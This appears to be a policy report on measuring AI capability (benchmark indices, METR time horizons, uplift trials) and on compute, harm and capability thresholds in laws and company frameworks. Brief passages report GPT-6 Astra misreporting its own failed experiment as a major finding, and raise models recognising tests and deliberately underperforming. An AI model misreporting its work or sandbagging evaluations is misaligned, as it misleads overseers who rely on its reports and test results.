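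An invented example shows how the linking works. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1, so that a model ten points above a test's difficulty scores 73% and one ten points below scores 27%. The old test has a difficulty of 120. A model from 2024 scores 73% on it, which puts the model at 130. The same model scores 27% on a new test, so the new test must have a difficulty of 140. A model from 2026 scores 73% on the new test, which puts it at 150. It would score about 95% on the old test, where small gaps between strong models are hard to see, but both models can be placed on the same scale because the 2024 model took both tests. The scale can keep extending upward as long as researchers add harder tests and some models take both old and new ones.

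The original paper estimated the values from 1,324 scores by 179 models. A test's slope measures how sharply it separates models. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the programming test WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal capability, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

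Very high scores are a problem for the method. With a slope of 0.21, a score of 99% implies a capability about 22 points above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% implies about 33 points, so one extra correct answer in a hundred could change the estimate a lot. A score of 100% would imply infinite capability, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) warns in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. Epoch AI reduces the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues think the method also overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

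A single number also doesn't show a model's particular strengths. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it had an ECI of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order reversed on an index built only from software engineering tests, where Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A cybersecurity agency might care more about the software engineering ranking.

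Merging tests into one index doesn't remove a fault they share. If most of the 41 benchmarks contain only tasks a computer can grade, the index will measure skill at such tasks.

### How the time horizon became unreliable in 2026

METR's time horizon comes from one set of tasks, not from such a chain of tests, and in 2026 the top models began to solve most of the long tasks.

METR measures how long each task takes humans by averaging the times of the people who succeed at it, or sometimes by using an expert's guess. Each AI agent then tries every task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Fitting the success curve described earlier requires failures as well as successes. If a model never fails, the data show that its horizon is long but not how long.

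Suppose a set includes 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and these largely determine the estimate. With β = 1, a model that solves 12 of them has a horizon of 24 hours. Solving 14 gives a horizon of 37 hours, and solving 16 gives 64 hours. Luck on four tasks can therefore change the estimate by a factor of more than 2.5.

This is close to what happened. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new set still had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in it that take more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy,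 we really mean it." In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

The interval doesn't cover every source of error. The horizons also depend on the shape of the curve. A model that fails a few very easy tasks gets a flatter curve, which raises its 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The human times are also uncertain. METR's averages leave out people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

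Fithian pointed out that some doublings are harder than others. This unevenness comes mainly from short tasks. Tasks that take between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The open-ended tasks in METR's November update are harder to grade. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. For policy, this may be the more useful result, since much of running a research project consists of judgments that no automatic test can check.

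### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Another approach is to test models on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

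The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. This score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because every output would have needed revision or been useless, and the items they missed were often the hard ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities, so a manager who trusted the report would have been worse off than with no report.

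The November round compared two newer models that roughly tie on the ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

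Epoch AI is one small research group, and its staff graded a limited number of tasks by hand, so the 17-point gap might shrink or reverse at a law firm. The gap is still good evidence that two models with the same index value can differ in how useful they are to a given employer.

The standard is also demanding, which makes progress look sudden. While a model's work rises from 65% to 95% of the standard, a person still has to check and fix it, so most of the labor savings may come after that point. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

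The Remote Labor Index measures something similar with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare each result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The Decoder reports that the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects at first and on 16.1% eight months later. Even 16.1% is low for models that had scored close to the maximum on many academic benchmarks, but it is more than six times the initial rate.

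### Getting it right every time

Most benchmark scores are averages over single attempts, whereas many uses of AI require it to work nearly every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam to measure consistency. It has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

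The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. A stricter measure was the probability of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 86% on that measure. The gaps between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

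Small error rates add up quickly over many attempts if the errors are spread at random. In that case, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% on single tries would give about 70% on the strict measure (0.978¹⁶). It actually got 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Concentrated errors are easier to manage, since a user can learn which jobs not to give the model. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

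Vision errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and most were misjudged positions or miscounted objects. These errors matter less to a hospital that wants AI to summarise letters than to one that wants it to read dials.

The team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. People got 90.8% of the sampled questions right, which is below the top models' scores on single tries. The team didn't test whether the same person would answer consistently, but if errors were random, a person at that level would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time. The exam shows that the best models still make surprising errors on simple tasks, but not that people are more reliable at them.

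### How much faster AI makes people

Uplift is closer to what a labour or security ministry wants to know, because it measures people's work with AI rather than a model's work alone. The best-known study is METR's 2025 trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed.

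The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%.

In screen recordings, the developers appeared to spend less time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well and held their code to a high standard, so the result may not apply to beginners or new projects.

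METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part in the first study now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. In February 2026 METR called these figures unreliable and said the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

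A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks where it helps. Suppose AI halves the time for five tasks and makes no difference to five others of the same length. The true saving is 25%, but if developers hold back four of the five tasks where AI helps, the study will find a saving of only about 8%.

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about how much Claude increases their productivity. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it, on average. They recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. In February 2026, 16 staff members estimated their gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. In a survey two months later, estimates of the gain from the stronger Claude Mythos Preview averaged around fourfold, again with a wide spread. Anthropic noted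 that a fourfold gain for individuals doesn't make the company's research four times as fast.

### Why self-reports and measurements differ

When people estimate in a survey how much time AI saves them, they compare their work with an imagined version of the same work without AI. The developers in METR's study made this comparison right after finishing the tasks, and they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. One plausible reason is that AI makes work less tiring, and people mistake less effort for less time.

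Surveys and trials may also measure different things. Anthropic's staff said that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, which included small tools and extra experiments. An engineer who produces more in a day can reasonably report higher productivity, even if no single task takes less time. METR's first trial couldn't detect such extra work, because the developers had chosen the tasks in advance. Whether the extra work counts as a gain depends on its value.

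People also tend to think of the tasks where AI helps most. If AI makes an engineer three times as fast at coding, and coding used to take 40% of the week, the full week's work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/3 ≈ 73% of the time. The engineer gets about 36% more done, but might remember the threefold gain when filling in the survey.

Finally, the groups differ. Anthropic's staff had newer models, know how to use them, and work for the company that sells them, so their self-reports are more likely to be too high. METR's later figures are more likely to be too low, because the most enthusiastic users dropped out of the study. Since the people and tools were so different, the true value for a third group may not fall between the two results.

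### What benchmarks are still good for

Benchmarks are still useful to officials, mainly because they produce results faster than trials. METR can usually measure a new model's time horizon in one to two weeks or a little more. Its first developer trial took months, and companies had released better models by the time the results appeared in July 2025. Benchmarks also let different people repeat the same measurement. Nobody can repeat the second developer study under the conditions of 2023, because few developers would now agree to work without AI.

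Benchmarks can also track the rate of change even if they get the level wrong. If METR overestimates every horizon by a factor of two, their doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler tested this by changing the analysis in several ways. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%.

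Different sets of tests also tend to agree. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from other benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Ho and colleagues found that overall capability explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). This agreement makes it unlikely that a few badly designed tests account for the general upward trend.

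The argument works only if the error stays about the same over time. If companies tune their models harder for the tests each year, scores will rise faster than ability, and every index built from those tests will have the same error. Ability can also rise faster than scores suggest. AI went from hard maths problems with known answers to important open problems sooner than most people who followed FrontierMath had expected. A few slower measurements of real work, such as the Remote Labor Index, are useful mainly for checking whether the gap between scores and ability is growing.

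### Questions to ask before relying on a score

Suppose a company reports that its new model scores 82% on a test of software repair, and a minister wants to know whether to act. Officials could start with these questions:

1. Is the tested model the one that people can buy or download? If not, ask for the score of the public version.
2. How many attempts did the model get, with which tools and at what cost? A result that costs £5,000 per task is a concern if the threat is a hostile state, but less so if it is a teenager.
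3. Who has seen the tasks? An independent institute could run 50 new ones and compare the scores.
4. How many tasks do the best models still fail? If the answer is only a handful, "at least this capable" is all that anyone can conclude.
5. Does the score describe an average or the worst case? For an AI system that sends out benefit payments, 98% accuracy could mean thousands of wrong payments a week.
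6. Has anyone compared scores on this test with results outside it, and did the comparison include models this strong?

A benchmark score can understate or overstate what a model can do, and readers should look first for the error that would be worse for them. An agency worried about misuse should ask how the score could be too low. The testers may have used a small computing budget or poor tools, or the model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. A department that wants to buy the model for its staff should ask how the score could be too high, and try the model on a month of the department's past work before signing the contract.

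## Numerical thresholds in laws and company safety frameworks

An official can ask follow-up questions about a benchmark score, but lawmakers have to set a legal threshold in advance. Lawmakers and AI companies have based thresholds on four things: the computing power used to train a model, the harm it might contribute to, its score on a secret test, and a written description of what it can do.

| Where the line appears | The line | What crossing it sets off | Status |
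|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Risk evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | Applies since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Public safety reports and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from the largest companies | In force since January 2026 |
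| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Nothing by itself; it defines the catastrophic risks that companies must manage | RAISE signed in December 2025, with duties due to begin in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A result on a classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Signed in June 2026, details unpublished |
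| Company frameworks | Descriptions of dangerous capabilities | Stronger safeguards, and in some frameworks a halt | Mostly voluntary |

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Third Way, a US think tank, laws most often define a frontier model by its training compute.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model on other grounds. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff in the relevant article of the Act.

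President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but SB 53 and a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, use the same threshold.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the US threshold of 10²⁶ make most sense relative to the models of 2023. GPT-4 was already above the EU threshold, but no known model had reached the US one when Biden signed his order, so the EU covered the best existing models and the United States covered only the next generation. Biden's order also set its threshold only until the Commerce Department chose a better one.

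### How to estimate the number of operations

A common estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) it processes in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

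6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

which is almost four times the EU line and well below the American one.

Someone who doesn't know N and D can estimate the compute from the hardware instead. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 60 days, each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips achieve 40% of that speed on average. The total is about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the true average could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the total could be from 3.1 to 5.2 × 10²⁵. This is precise enough to place the model between the two thresholds, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about a model close to one of them.

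### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute thresholds count operations as a stand-in for a model's capability. Caputo explains that compute was a good stand-in because of "scaling laws", the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as developers add compute and data. Before training began, a regulator could therefore estimate roughly how capable a model would be. Large training runs also need thousands of scarce, expensive chips, so only a few rich companies could cross the threshold, and small developers and ordinary users could ignore it.

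The link between compute and capability has since become weaker in three ways.

Developers keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, an equally capable one would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. By then, a model as capable as the first to cross the American threshold would be below even the European one.

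A second change is that training done after the initial training on huge amounts of text has become more important. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts problems and its developers reward good results. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, warns that such steps can change what a model can do while using little compute. Caputo doubted that the EU's wording covered them unless it was read broadly, though an explanatory paragraph in the Act says that fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data count towards the compute total. Even so, a regulator who adds up the operations might see 5% more compute and not realize that the model has become much better at breaking into networks.

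Finally, users can increase a model's ability by letting it reason for longer, as Gemini 4 Carbon's large gains on maths tasks showed. Thresholds on training compute do not count this extra computation. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model of Llama's size would need about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations for 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or roughly two ten-billionths of its training compute.

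Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and wants regulators to pair them with capability evaluations. This is a reasonable use of a crude number, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some unnecessary testing. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, since nobody is required to test it, and efficiency gains make such models more likely.

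### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Harm thresholds measure harm directly, so they don't need a proxy such as training compute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the number of training operations to determine which companies it covers, and the harm threshold to determine which risks they have to plan for.

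Lawmakers have changed the thresholds from one bill or version to the next. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold for cyberattack damage at $500 million. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. These changes seem to come more from bargaining and harmonisation than from new calculations. The exact number may not matter much in a definition, since a company that takes the risk of 60 deaths seriously will probably do the same for 40.

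The bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe the harm before it happens, so a company has to estimate it. Anterola and colleagues do this for each type of attack with

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 2,000 serious attempts a year to extort money from hospitals, 1% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 2%, it adds another $200 million.

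This model would do $1 billion of damage in five years without reaching the threshold in SB 53, which counts damage from a single incident. Each of the 20 extra attacks a year would do only a hundredth of the damage needed to reach it. Legislators chose this rule deliberately because they wanted to target catastrophes. But an official who hears that a model is below the "billion-dollar threshold" shouldn't conclude that it will do less than a billion dollars of damage in total.

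Federal rules might also override both state laws. In 2026 OpenAI proposed writing both laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then overriding the state versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The classified cyber benchmark

The value of the newest American threshold is not public. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking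 agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30-day limit was a compromise. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

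The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House decided to share the details only with participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited people briefed on the framework, who said that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. There was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". A month later, a source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

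If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best current model, the threshold rises whenever a better model comes out. A model could be covered in August, while a rival with the same hacking skills might not be covered in December. The exclusion of open models, which anyone can download, creates another gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that this exclusion leaves advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen to other policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that coverage will be incomplete if major developers decline to take part.

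### What secrecy prevents

Keeping some of a cyber test secret stops developers from training a model on those tasks. It also withholds a detailed list of what the NSA considers alarming, which would be useful to attackers, and makes it harder for a model to recognise the test and deliberately score below the threshold.

But the rule can be public even if the tasks are secret. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls, for which the US government has for decades published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while classifying its assessment methods. A developer could use a similar public threshold for AI to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

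Because the NSA's benchmark is secret, nobody outside government can check it for faults like those reviewers found in OSWorld and FrontierMath. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers.

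It is also unclear how much the threshold matters in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only". In October, Adam Conner, who wrote that piece, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered (Conner 2026).

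More recent reporting supports part of this argument. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He also reports that at least three companies told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause this work. VandeHei considers this "smart, proactive thinking", and perhaps it was, but outsiders cannot tell whether the rejected or pulled-back models crossed the benchmark's threshold, failed some other test or concerned someone senior.

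### Three companies on cyberattacks

Company frameworks are public, so anyone can compare their wording. Anterola and colleagues describe what three of these frameworks included about cyberattacks as of July 2026.

| Company | Version | The line for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | April 2025 | The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
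| OpenAI, "Critical" | April 2025 | Without human help, the model develops working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | None |

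OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes what would happen as a result. A model that can break into a typical company's network from start to finish has probably reached OpenAI's "High" level. Whether it has reached Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how many criminals would use it and how much more damage they would do than without generative AI.

That in turn depends on who can access the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a factor for the type of release, which is 1 for a model the public can use through the company's servers. Suppose such a release would add $800 million of harm a year. If vetting customers reduces the factor to 0.1, the added harm is $80 million, and if publishing the model's weights for download raises it to 3, the added harm is $2.4 billion. The same model could be far below or far above a threshold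 based on harm, while its position on OpenAI's scale stays the same.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a category for serious cyberattacks, such as hard-to-detect network intrusions, but said the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". The February 2026 version dropped the category without defining either. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but the policy no longer commits it to any particular safeguard if the results are bad.

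In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, which prompted the executive order. Anthropic's own policy had no cyber threshold. The company still warned the public, which shows that a company can act responsibly without a written threshold, but outsiders had no commitment to hold it to.

### Three companies on biological weapons

The companies' wording on biological risk is more similar, at least in the 2025 versions. Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold was the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind referred to people with low to medium resources and, again, to additional expected harm at severe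 scale.

All three are about uplift, so the result depends on the baseline. OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with those tools, 12% with everything available today except the new model, and 15% with the new model. The model triples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools, but adds three percentage points compared with today's alternatives. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small steps from each looking harmless, while a current baseline better shows what would change if the company withheld this one model.

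### Why outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a line

Words such as "reasonably", "meaningful" and "severe" leave a lot of room for judgment, and the company decides how to apply them. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on their own unpublished tests. An outsider may therefore know the model's public benchmark scores and the wording of the threshold, but not the unpublished test result that connects them.

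Sometimes a company doesn't know whether its own model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, raising its risk rating to high. Both companies acted before there was proof that the model had crossed the threshold. That seems sensible, but it also means that activated safeguards don't show that a model can help a novice build a weapon.

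Thresholds are also hard to compare between companies. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine of 12 published safety policies and conditions for halting development in eight. They worry about a race to the bottom, in which one company adopts a vaguer threshold and its competitors feel pressure to do the same. They propose a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, though any company could set a stricter one. They would measure cyberattacks by expected harm and automated AI research by the rate of progress. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to justify a number.

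### What 166 experts thought

In September and October 2024, before most of these thresholds existed, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts what makes a good threshold (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

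| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

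Most participants also agreed that companies should disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold. By these standards, the classified benchmark does badly on the quality that experts rated highest. A compute threshold does well on verifiability but badly on remaining useful as AI changes.

Experts disagreed most about whether any thresholds should use training compute. They also split on whether a company should pause development when a model crosses a capability threshold, and on whether open models need separate thresholds. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, which is surprisingly weak support for the approach most AI laws have taken.

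People from the private sector were more sceptical of using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny, averaging −0.17 against 0.79 for everyone else. They were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). These gaps may come from only 12 people in the private sector and 33 others, since every average that Schuett and colleagues give for this comparison is a multiple of 1/12 for the first group and 1/33 for the second.

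Of the 45 participants in a parallel public consultation, 26 said that compute thresholds should complement other types of threshold, three thought compute was enough alone, and four strongly opposed using it. Neither exercise is strong evidence for thresholds as such, because the survey included no question about whether they are an appropriate tool, though some participants volunteered doubts.

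### Changing the value and changing the measure

California's governor asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends starting from the outcome a policy is meant to achieve. It also recommends that governments be able to update a threshold's value and replace the metric itself.

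Updating a threshold's value may not be enough, and at some point the regulator needs to measure something else. For example, a regulator could lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ to keep up with more efficient training. The lower threshold would cover many more models, including some harmless ones, and it still wouldn't detect an ability that comes from longer reasoning.

Existing laws differ in how easily their thresholds can be changed. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold and add other indicators without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The NSA can presumably change its benchmark at any time, which is the most flexible arrangement but the hardest for outsiders to track.

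LawAI suggests that laws should name a capable body to update their thresholds, give it the necessary information and expertise, require periodic reviews and state their purpose. The purpose matters most when the metric changes. If a law contains only "10²⁶ operations", an agency can't judge whether a cyber test would serve the same purpose. If the law also states that its aim is to find models that could help a small group shut down a power grid, the agency can check which measure identifies them. Developers plan training runs months ahead and need some warning of changes. An agency could announce a new metric and publish results on both the old and new ones for a year before the change takes effect.

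## How thresholds without data behind them mislead

The power to change a threshold helps only if someone can tell that its value is wrong, which is hard if the value never came from data. Suppose a regulator learns that cybercriminals do half as much damage as it had expected. It still can't tell whether to raise a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to 2 × 10²⁶, because no calculation connects the threshold to the amount of damage.

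### Four degrees of grounding

Few AI thresholds are fully grounded in data about the outcome of concern, but some come much closer than others.

| Basis | Where the value comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes | People compared values of the indicator with what happened | The invented 80% repair score, above which amateurs broke into many more test networks |
| Measured trend | A multiple of a past rate, or a break from it | AI progress several times faster than its earlier trend |
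| Structured expert judgement | Experts followed a written procedure and gave ranges as well as best guesses | A panel's estimate of how much a model raises the chance of an attack |
| Convention | Someone chose it, often because it is round | $1 billion in damage |

A trend shows what is unusual, which may or may not be harmful. Experts can estimate harm that has never occurred, but nobody can check those estimates against events. A convention contains no information about danger, but it can still be useful because, like a speed limit, it is easier to enforce than a request to act sensibly.

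Many thresholds combine several of these bases. A short procedure is enough to grade most of them:

1. Name the outcome that the threshold is supposed to warn about.
2. Look for the calculation that produced the number. If there isn't one, the threshold is a convention.
3. Label each input to the calculation as a count, a fitted trend, an expert estimate with a recorded range, or an assumption.
4. Vary each input across its plausible range. The threshold gets the grade of the weakest input that can change the verdict.

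The fourth step matters because a calculation can include a wild guess and still give a reliable conclusion if the guess hardly affects the result. One good statistic also can't make a conclusion reliable if it depends on an assumption.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a threshold with good data behind it produces false alarms, and often more of them than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of new models are dangerous. A test flags 80% of the dangerous ones, but also 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 80 of the 100 dangerous models and 180 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

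80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

The test catches 80% of dangerous models, but more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. An official who hears the 80% figure could easily mistake it for the probability that a flagged model is dangerous. The test is better at clearing models, since only 20 of the 740 that pass (2.7%) are dangerous.

The probability that a flagged model is dangerous depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. It is only 7.5% if they make up 2% of all models, but 63% if they make up 30%.

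Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous models pass. The test might then flag 50% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Of the flagged models, 53% would be dangerous, but 50 dangerous models would pass instead of 20. Keeping the original threshold and giving the flagged models a second test can do better. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 64% of the models flagged by both tests are dangerous.

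These calculations need three inputs: the share of models that are dangerous, the share of those that the test catches, and the share of safe models that it flags by mistake. Measuring them requires a collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe. No such collection exists for catastrophic harm, so nobody can tell whether a threshold for it would produce 30% false alarms or 95%.

### When acting on an alarm pays

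An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. The standard rule is to act if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the loss that acting would prevent and C is the cost of acting. Suppose that delaying a release costs $60 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million if the model is dangerous. Delay is then worthwhile whenever p is above 60/500, or 12%. Before the test, p is 10%, so the company should go ahead. A flag raises it to 31%, which justifies the delay, and a pass lowers it to 2.7%.

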